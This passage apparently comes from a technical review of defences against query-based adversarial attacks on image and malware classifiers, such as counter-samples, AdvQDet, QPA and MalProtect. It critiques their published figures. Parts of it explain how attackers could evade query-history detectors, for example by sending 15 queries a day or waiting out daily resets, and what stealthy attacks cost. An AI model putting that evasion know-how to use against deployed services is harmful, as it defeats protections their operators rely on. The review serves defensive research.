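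The journal version gives averages of 67.7% and 74.7% across all ten attacks, so these are not updates of the preprint's figures. Its abstract presents them as increases from 3.5% and 13%. Those lower figures are close to the average failure rates for the undefended networks in the table, 3.1% and 13.2%, so they are not the results of earlier defences.

The preprint gives two values for the bandit attack on CIFAR-10, 0.491 (used in the table above) and 0.594. The second is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the ImageNet figure. The averages support this, since 0.491 gives the reported 0.68 and 67.7%, while 0.594 would give 0.70 and 68.8%.

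Bokobza and Mirsky conclude that counter-samples beat adversarial training on six attacks and perform similarly on the other four. The count of six is right for each dataset, but "similarly" overstates how well counter-samples did on the other four. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump failed on 92.2% of images against adversarial training and 48.5% against counter-samples. GeoDA also failed more often against adversarial training on both datasets.

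However, the adversarially trained ImageNet network misclassified more than half of the pictures before any attack, and failure rates exclude these pictures. Accuracy under attack includes them. On ImageNet, accuracy under HopSkipJump was 44% with adversarial training and 59% with counter-samples, and counter-samples also gave higher accuracy under the other nine attacks. On CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less, accuracy under HopSkipJump was 78% with adversarial training and 44% with counter-samples. The ImageNet comparison also depends on the choice of network. Qin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 61.6%, so adversarial training need not reduce accuracy as much as it did here.

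### Averaging and larger steps

The preprint tests two adaptive strategies. The first, averaging over repeated queries, had greatly weakened the noise defences but hardly affected counter-samples. The largest fall in attack failure rate after ten repeats was from 0.651 to 0.551, for SignHunter on CIFAR-10. Square Attack's failure rate rose slightly on both datasets, from 0.474 to 0.489 and from 0.519 to 0.544.

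With averaging, the failure rate of NES on ImageNet rose from 0.658 to 0.910, even though the attacker could send ten times as many queries. In the linear example, an attacker past the low point would get the wrong answer to every comparison if there were no random noise, but the noise occasionally makes an answer right. Averaging removes these accidental right answers. The same thing may have happened here, though the other ImageNet attacks changed little. Some of the differences between figures may also be due to chance. Several ImageNet rates, such as 0.2375 and 0.8125, are exact multiples of one eightieth, which suggests that some attacks ran on far fewer than 1,000 pictures.

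In the second strategy, the attacker takes longer steps, hoping to outpace the service's. The next table gives failure rates against counter-samples for steps of normal, double and tenfold length. The last column gives the failure rate against random noise defence (RND), also with tenfold steps.

| Attack | Images | Ordinary | Double | Tenfold | RND, tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | CIFAR-10 | 0.764 | 0.465 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
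| ZO-SignSGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.764 | 0.448 | 0.206 | 0.202 |
| Bandit | CIFAR-10 | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| SimBA | CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.610 |
| NES | ImageNet | 0.658 | 0.383 | 0.759 | 0.545 |
| ZO-SignSGD | ImageNet | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.779 |
| Bandit | ImageNet | 0.594 | 0.550 | 0.570 | 0.430 |
| SimBA | ImageNet | 0.873 | 0.860 | 0.890 | 0.784 |

(For ZO-SignSGD on CIFAR-10 with ordinary steps, the preprint's main results give 0.730 instead of 0.764.)

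On CIFAR-10, making the attacker's steps ten times larger removed the whole advantage of counter-samples over plain noise against NES and ZO-SignSGD. The linear example may explain this, because a step that lowers the true margin by more than 2.6 can take the attacker from above the low point to across the boundary without the attacker ever receiving a misleading score.

The remaining 20% of failures may have little to do with the defence. With tenfold steps, NES failed on 16% to 22% of CIFAR-10 pictures against each of the seven input transformations tested, including simple smoothing and JPEG compression. Steps that long are probably too coarse for some pictures. Steps of intermediate length, say five times the usual, might therefore succeed more often than double or tenfold steps, but the preprint reports no results for lengths between those two.

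Doubling the usual step length on ImageNet cut the NES attack's failure rate from 0.658 to 0.383, which is still about three times its rate against either noise defence at the same step length. Bokobza and Mirsky consider the ImageNet defence robust to longer steps because the attacks' failure rates rise again at ten times the usual length, but an attacker would choose the length that works best. The bandit attack and SimBA gained little from longer steps on either dataset.

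The preprint's claim of robustness therefore holds for averaging but only partly for longer steps. The preprint does not report an attack that combines the two. According to the abstract of the journal version, the defence was also more robust than competing defences under adaptive attacks designed to bypass it.

### After the picture crosses the boundary

Once a picture crosses into the "dog" region, the model predicts "dog" and the service makes the picture more dog-like. In the linear example with c = 16, the service turns a true margin of −0.1 into −7.7. The model was only 52% sure of "dog", but the attacker sees more than 99.9% confidence.

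Bokobza and Mirsky acknowledge that the gradient steps become useless at this point, which is one reason for adding noise first. If the picture has only just crossed the boundary, the noise may carry it back, and the service then moves it towards the correct class. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the gradient has a length of 13.5, as in the rough estimate above, the noise typically shifts the margin by 0.27. It would return a picture with a margin of −0.1 to the correct side 36% of the time, but a picture with a margin of −0.5 only 3% of the time. The attacker therefore needs to go only slightly further, and can tell that a picture is far enough past the boundary by sending it several times and counting how often each label comes back.

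Noise can also push a correctly classified picture across the decision boundary. A customer's picture with a true margin of 0.1 would be misclassified as "dog" 36% of the time, and the gradient steps would make the service report high confidence in that label each time.

Bokobza and Mirsky cite the hedge defence, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, for the idea that noise can undo a weak adversarial example. The defence starts from a random point near the incoming picture and takes 20 steps that raise the loss for all classes at once. These steps are supposed to change a wrong label more easily than a right one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked it with knowledge of the defence and full access to the network, allowing changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network they started from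 had 63.0% accuracy under attack without the defence and 61.0% with it. The defence made almost no difference on two other networks. These were white-box attacks, so they don't measure how the noise in counter-samples affects a query attacker, but they show that an informed attacker need not produce the fragile examples the hedge defence depends on.

If the gradient steps are too short to change the predicted class, they don't affect an attacker who reads only labels, so that attacker faces only a noise defence. The CIFAR-10 results agree with this. SignOPT's failure rate was 0.848 against counter-samples and 0.852 against RND, and HopSkipJump's was 0.485 and 0.439. The ten attacks tested did not include RayS, which was very effective against noise in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Counter-samples with similar noise would probably do little better against it.

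### An earlier defence without the noise

Bokobza and Mirsky describe counter-samples as, to their knowledge, the first stateless defence against query attacks that directly counters the attacker's objective. But in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues had already proposed a layer that moves each incoming picture towards its predicted class. Their layer adds no noise and takes two steps, each of which changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, according to the sign of the gradient.

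Alfarra and colleagues tested the layer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images, allowing the attacker up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, NES | CIFAR-10, bandit | ImageNet, NES | ImageNet, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 17.2% | 21.0% | 58.2% |
| Small noise defence | 25.5% | 84.3% | 60.2% | 73.2% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 72.7% | 86.4% | 66.0% | 74.4% |

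The layer outperformed noise in every test without lowering clean accuracy. The bandit attack was a weak test on ImageNet because it left even the undefended network with 58.2% accuracy.

Alfarra and colleagues also give a theorem about SimBA. Suppose that after each SimBA step the defence steps back along the same direction, leaving a fraction r of the attacker's step. According to the theorem, SimBA never succeeds if r is zero or less. Otherwise, the number of queries sufficient for SimBA to reach a given precision grows by a factor of roughly 1/r when the steps are short, so undoing half of each step doubles it. But the service cannot know which direction SimBA has just tried, because it stores no earlier queries. A larger sufficient number also does not prove that the attack needs more queries.

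In the linear example, steps based only on the gradient's sign add the same amount to every margin, so they cannot reverse any comparison, but they can still hide comparisons from an attacker who reads probabilities. Adding 20 to the margin brings the top probability within a few billionths of 1, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. Croce and colleagues attribute the layer's results to this kind of flattening. They point out that the layer keeps the original network's decision boundary, since making a classifier more confident in its answer does not change the answer.

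They then attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with RayS, using 10,000 queries and changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had reported 79.2% for the defended network under a set of white-box attacks and Square Attack. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network also transferred to the defended one, reducing the accuracy of both to 63.7%. Alfarra and colleagues concede that any image that fools the original network also fools the defended one, but they regard an attacker with this much access as the least realistic kind.

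The added noise makes counter-samples a different defence, so these results don't carry over exactly, but they do separate the effect of the gradient steps from that of the noise. The steps contributed nothing against label-only attacks. Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that run an optimisation while classifying each image. None improved significantly on the best fixed networks, and four weakened the underlying network.

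### What each answer costs

Each gradient step requires one forward and one backward pass. With ten steps and a final classification, a counter-sample takes 11 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with one forward pass without the defence. Croce and colleagues measured 8 times the usual running time for the anti-adversary layer, which takes two steps, and 46 times for the hedge defence, which takes 20. At a similar rate per step, ten steps would take around 23 times the usual running time. Bokobza and Mirsky found that one or two steps work about as well as ten, so a service could avoid most of this extra running time.

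The defence would also mislead customers who use the scores. In the linear example with c = 16, the returned margin never falls below 3.7, which corresponds to a confidence of 97.6%. If the photo archive sent a picture whose true scores were 0.7 for "Night" and 0.3 for one other label, the service would report more than 99% for "Night". The archive's threshold of 0.8 would no longer filter out anything. Bokobza and Mirsky measure the effect on honest users by accuracy, which doesn't change when a correct label is returned with an exaggerated score. If the scores are this misleading, a service could achieve much the same by adding noise and returning only labels.

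### Pushing the picture the other way

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, January 2026) moves pictures away from their predicted class instead of towards it. The method tries to recover the original picture's label from a finished adversarial example that a separate detector has flagged, rather than disrupt the attacker's search. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car that meets an altered stop sign. The car needs to know what the sign originally was, because rejecting it as suspicious would not make the car stop.

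The method relies on attackers preferring small changes. An attack that minimises its perturbation usually ends just across the decision boundary, so a small change away from the wrong class should move the picture back across it. The defender has the network's parameters, so they can use an ordinary white-box attack to make this change. In the simplest version, the defender computes the gradient once, moves the picture further and further along it until the label changes, and takes the new label as the estimate of the original one.

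Morimoto and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each attack and dataset. They made the examples with a standard library's default settings and did not adapt the attacks to the method. The method recovered the right label for 99.1% to 100% of examples from HopSkipJump, which ends with a binary search towards the decision boundary and so leaves its examples very close to it. The rate was 91.1% to 98.9% for LocalSearch, a score-based attack that changes a few pixels at a time and can end further from the boundary.

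A two-class classifier that stops labelling a picture "dog" must label it "cat", but one with a thousand classes may assign a third label instead. This becomes more likely the more the picture has to change. Morimoto and colleagues expect the defence to have more difficulty with targeted attacks that aim for an unlikely class, because these need larger changes. An attacker who knows about the defence could cause the same difficulty by continuing the attack after the label has changed.

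The method also depends heavily on the detector. It keeps altering a flagged picture until the label changes, so any correctly classified picture that the detector flags by mistake ends up with a wrong label. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches all of these but also flags 1% of ordinary pictures. About ten of every eleven flagged pictures would then be ordinary. An attacker could also cause a wrong label by altering a picture just so that the detector flags it, without having to find an adversarial example.

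## 2022–2026: defences with and without memory in deployed services

Counter-samples and other stateless defences treat an attacker's ten-thousandth query exactly like the first. A company that sells access to a classifier and uses such a defence doesn't have to store, search or protect past queries, or know which queries come from the same person. It turns no customers away, and an attacker gains nothing by waiting for stored queries to expire. The published figures best support this last advantage.

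### The cost of a query store

AdvQDet stores an encoding of 512 numbers for each picture and compares it with the encodings of all earlier pictures. Wang and colleagues estimate that a million users with 100 queries each would fill 190.73 GB, or 95.37 GB if each number takes two bytes instead of four. A company with a million customers can easily afford that much storage. But the estimate leaves out the model's answers, which AdvQDet must also keep because it reuses them. If the service returns scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at two bytes each, the answers take up about twice as much space as the two-byte encodings.

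Searching the store is harder. Wang and colleagues needed 2.63 milliseconds to compare one picture with a million stored encodings on a single graphics card. Their million users would leave 100 million encodings, so at that rate a full search would take about a quarter of a second per query. Approximate search is much faster but can miss the closest match. Li and colleagues designed QPA, which links similar queries into graphs and keeps only the 20 most suspicious graphs in memory. They measured an average of 14.5 milliseconds per ImageNet picture.

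Some stateless defences need more computation than others. Counter-samples takes several gradient steps for every query, while adding random noise needs almost no computation.

A shared store also creates risks. If a service rejects near-duplicates, someone whose first query is rejected learns that another customer has probably sent a similar picture. If the service uses AdvQDet, an attacker could send an adversarial version of a picture before its owner sends the original. The service would then probably match the two and give the owner the wrong label stored for the adversarial version.

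### Accounts and false alarms

Blacklight, QPA and AdvQDet differ from the 2019 detector in comparing each query with past queries from all users. They work without identifying the sender, so stateless defences no longer have that advantage over them. However, a shared history means that a legitimate user's image can now match another user's.

In Li and colleagues' simulated traffic, where 1% of queries belonged to attacks, QPA wrongly flagged an average of 0.04% of ordinary pictures, or 400 per million. Random noise with a strength of 0.02 caused about 19,000 additional wrong answers per million ImageNet pictures, and counter-samples caused about 7,000. A stateless service rejects no customers, but it may give far more of them a wrong answer that they have no way of noticing.

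False alarms mainly affect customers who send similar pictures, such as video frames or traffic signs. These customers have a higher false alarm rate than these averages and may get false alarms every day.

### Waiting for the store to empty

QPA limits the size of its history by deleting it every 24 hours, so an attacker can stop when the service starts rejecting queries and continue the next day. Li and colleagues estimate that attacking one picture this way would take 333 days, which they consider unrealistic. They divided the average number of queries an attack needs (6,721) by the average number QPA receives before it first detects an attack (20.2).

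But the average covers six attacks on four datasets, and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accounts for more than half of the total. An attacker would choose a quick attack, so the table repeats the division for individual cases, using Li and colleagues' figures.

| Attack and pictures | Queries needed | Queries before detection | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, MNIST | 49,570 | 20.3 | 2,442 |
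| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 13,237 | 17.7 | 748 |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | 346 | 17.8 | 19 |
| SurFree, celebrity faces | 191 | 18.2 | 10 |
| SurFree, CIFAR-10 | 167 | 45.2 | 4 |

An attacker can avoid detection completely by sending 15 queries a day, because QPA examines only graphs with more than 15 queries. At that rate, the average Square Attack on ImageNet would finish in about 23 days. Queries about different pictures normally form separate graphs, so the attacker can work on many pictures at once.

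Keeping the history for a week instead of a day would make the attacker wait seven times as long, but the store would be about seven times as large. Wang and colleagues set no time limit for AdvQDet's store in their estimate. If a service emptied it daily, the ten runs in which Ali and colleagues fooled the classifier on 39% of pictures would take ten days.

### What a service gains by remembering

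A stateless defence does not make queries harder as an attacker sends more of them. The attacker can use some queries to learn how the defence behaves, then apply that knowledge to every later image. A service that detects an attack can slow the account down, close it or stop giving new information. Closing accounts makes an attack more expensive only if new accounts cost something, and Li and colleagues assume they cost almost nothing.

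Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Markov Games* that memory is necessary to stop HopSkipJump, the label-only attack that counts votes at the decision boundary. If a model always returns its top label, each stage of the attack works, and the adversarial picture keeps getting closer to the original. The service must therefore sometimes return something else. To do this without misleading honest customers, it has to treat two identical pictures differently when only one is part of an attack, and it cannot identify that one from the picture alone.

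The argument assumes that the model has adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. If a stateless defence such as randomised smoothing can prove that there are none, a truthful answer does no harm. But no defence described so far can prove this with useful accuracy for ordinary photographs and the usual maximum-norm budget.

### Malware classifiers

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compared defences with and without memory on classifiers that label software as malicious or harmless. The classifier receives a list of ones and zeros showing which features a program has, such as calls to particular system functions. An attacker can only add or remove whole features, and the altered malware must still work. The attacks therefore copied features from harmless programs into malware over successive queries until the label changed, using only the labels the classifier returned.

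The black-box attack evaded six defences without memory more than 70% of the time on average, and 100% of the time in some cases. These defences included an adversarially trained network, groups of models that vote, and systems that keep switching between models. With MalProtect in front of the same models, the attack's success rate never exceeded about 18%, and a stronger attacker who had the training data reached about 20%.

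Rashid and Such also tested three earlier kinds of detector. One measures how many features differ between queries. Another, PRADA, which was built to catch people copying a model, checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution. The third is the 2019 detector, adapted to software. The table gives the evasion rates of the stronger attack, averaged over the six models. The rates without a detector are the highest reached, and those for MalProtect are its best results.

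| Programs | No detector | Feature differences | PRADA | 2019 detector | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android (AndroZoo) | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| Windows (SLEIPNIR) | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| Android (DREBIN) | 91% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% | 6% |

Memory of earlier queries was not enough on its own. MalProtect combines several warning signs, including a query's distance from earlier queries and the number of features it shares with them, and a small model uses them to classify whether an attack is under way. If it detects one, the service answers "malware", so the attacker sees no rejection to learn from.

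MalProtect's most influential warning sign comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress ordinary programs and rebuild them, which makes larger errors on unusual ones. MalProtect compares the error on the latest query with the largest error on the training data. This requires no memory of earlier queries, so a stateless filter could do the same. Rashid and Such's results show that MalProtect works much better than the six defences, but not how much of the difference is due to memory. None of the six transformed the input or misled the attacker's search, so the results are not direct evidence about noise or counter-samples.

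Rashid and Such also tested MalProtect against an attacker with full knowledge of it and found no significant increase in evasion. This attacker changed fewer features at a time and removed a set proportion of them at each step. This is cruder than searching for features that reduce the autoencoder's error, which an informed attacker would have good reason to try.

MalProtect keeps only the latest 10,000 queries. Rashid and Such put the storage at 0.08 MB, which is eight bytes per query and far too little for lists of up to 58,975 features. They may have measured only the list of memory addresses where the queries are stored. At one bit per feature, the largest store would take about 74 MB, which is still no obstacle. Time is a bigger obstacle, because checking the full history took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds in the worst case, and this grows in proportion to the number of stored queries. At a service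 with a million queries a day, 10,000 queries would cover only about 14 minutes.

### Random crops in front of a detector

A service can combine both kinds of defence. Ali and colleagues added random resized cropping to AdvQDet and tested the combination against their own attack, DazzlePatch, which disguises a picture by surrounding it with unrelated photographs. Cropping cuts away some of this disguise. The table gives attack success rates on 200 ImageNet pictures, including successes from earlier runs.

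| Perturbation budget | Runs so far | AdvQDet alone | With random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| Raised to 0.07 | 16 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Raised to 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Ali and colleagues write in their abstract that cropping reduced attack success "by up to 26.5%". This should read 26.5 percentage points, because it is the difference between 75.5% and 49.0%. The relative reduction is about 35% in that table row and 48% in the first.

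In the first run, cropping raised the share of queries that AdvQDet caught from 40.55% to 55.90%, which supports the explanation that cropping exposes the disguise. The random crops probably also make the scores noisier, but the two effects can't be separated without results for cropping alone.

The attackers then adapted by using a smaller central patch, averaging over 20 versions of each picture instead of three, and raising the limit from 700 queries to 5,000. In a single run with a budget of 0.05, their success rate rose from 11% to 17%, and AdvQDet caught only 16.87% of the queries. The combined defences made the attack need more queries but did not stop it.

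A more general reason to combine the two kinds of defence is that an attacker can weaken random noise by averaging over repeated queries, but repeated pictures are the easiest pattern for a detector to notice.

### When both sides adapt

Most tests fix the defence and let the attacker adapt to it, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let both sides learn by trial and error. Their defence encodes each query and checks whether it lies within a certain distance of the last query it classified as part of an attack. If so, the service returns the second most probable class instead of rejecting the query. The defender learns how to set this distance. The attacker learns how to set the step sizes and other attack settings and, where necessary, how to alter the images to disguise its queries.

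The attacks were targeted and label-only, with 5,000 queries each, and a Euclidean distance of 3 or less counted as success. BAGS is a random search in which every query is a possible adversarial example. The table shows success rates in 100 attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

| Attacker | Defender | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | No defence | 5% | 100% |
| Learns | No defence | 100% | 100% |
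| Standard settings | Fixed distance | 0% | 7% |
| Learns | Fixed distance | 93% | 85% |
| Learns | Trained earlier, now fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Trained earlier, now fixed | Learns | 0% | 0% |
| Learns | Learns (best case for attacker) | 5% | 23% |
| Learns | Learns (best case for defender) | 0% | 1% |

The fixed defence appeared almost perfect against standard attacks, but not against attacks that learned. BAGS appeared harmless with its standard settings, but once it had learned better ones, it succeeded every time against an undefended network. A designer who tested only standard attacks would therefore have overestimated the defence and underestimated BAGS.

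Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that their adaptive defence limits the attack success rate to 23% even in the worst case. That is true on CIFAR-10 when both the attacker and the defence learn, but the rate on MNIST was 36%. Against a defence that had stopped learning, the BAGS attack reached 30% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on MNIST.

Their defence's performance also depended on which attacks it was trained against. When it was trained on other attacks, the adapted HopSkipJump of Feng and colleagues succeeded 50% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the defence did no better than Blacklight in the same test. Retraining it against that attack reduced the success rate to 5%.

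A real service would find this retraining difficult. The experiments rewarded the defender for catching attack queries and penalised it for blocking legitimate ones, which requires knowing which queries are attacks. A company would have to simulate attacks in advance and hope that real ones were similar. About half the simulated queries in the experiments were attacks, whereas a real service might receive very few.

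### Attacks that need few queries or none

A transfer attacker may send the service only the finished adversarial image. The service's query history then contains nothing to compare it with, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AdvQDet cannot stop such attacks. Defences that distort the service's output scores don't help either. Input transformations may disrupt an adversarial example made without them, but an attacker who knows the transformation can include it when attacking the surrogate model.

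Adversarial training can help against attackers who use publicly available models to craft transfer attacks. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) consider such attackers more realistic than those who have the victim's parameters. They used game theory to design *PubDef*, a defence that trains networks against these attacks, and evaluated it with 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, PubDef kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network, and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary pictures.

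This protection covers a narrower threat than ordinary adversarial training does. An attacker who can query the service could use its answers to train a private substitute model, or run a query attack directly. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier defence that reduced transfer attacks but later proved vulnerable to query attacks using either scores or labels. A service that expects both transfer and query attacks needs to test its defence against both.

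*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines transfer attacks outside image classification, on a malware detector in actual use. The attack uses a model's gradient to choose which parts of a file to change, tries several replacements and keeps the best. Trying more replacements helped, but with diminishing returns. Running these trials on a surrogate takes computing time but sends no queries to the service.

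### What real attackers do and pay

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who brought together researchers from industry and universities, could not identify a real attacker who calculates gradients to evade a machine-learning system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems. It adds that outsiders usually can't query these systems, and that the most practical attacks make simple, blind changes without any queries.

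This is good reason to doubt that white-box attacks are common. It is weaker reason to doubt that query attacks are common, because Square Attack and SimBA work by trial and error, as an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning might. A lack of known cases is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, since the system labels a successful evasion as harmless.

If real attackers use queries, some queries are riskier for them than others. Research papers usually count every query equally, but Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this makes little sense for a filter against malware or harmful pictures. A query that the filter flags can lead to a slower connection or a suspended account, while one that passes attracts no attention.

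Many of the queries in label-only attacks are flagged because these attacks work at the decision boundary. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) puts the share at roughly half. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks with 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some needed many more queries in total. According to *Rewriting the Budget*, such stealthy attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones.

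Whether a stealthy attack is cheaper than an ordinary one depends on how much each flagged query costs the attacker. Suppose an ordinary attack sends 5,000 queries, half of them flagged, and a stealthy one sends 100 flagged queries and two million others. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the ordinary attack costs $7.50 and the stealthy one about $3,000. The stealthy attack avoids 2,400 flags, so it is cheaper overall only if each flag costs the attacker more than about $1.25. If the service closes an account after every ten flags, each account would have to cost the attacker more than about $12.50.

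*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Detecting them requires some memory, but far less than AdvQDet or QPA uses. The service needs only one counter per account, or about 4 MB for a million accounts at four bytes each. The counter doesn't compare images, so it doesn't penalise honest customers for sending similar ones. However, the service must know which queries belong together, and the method works only where one of the labels is suspicious in itself, as in a malware filter but not in a classifier of cats and dogs.
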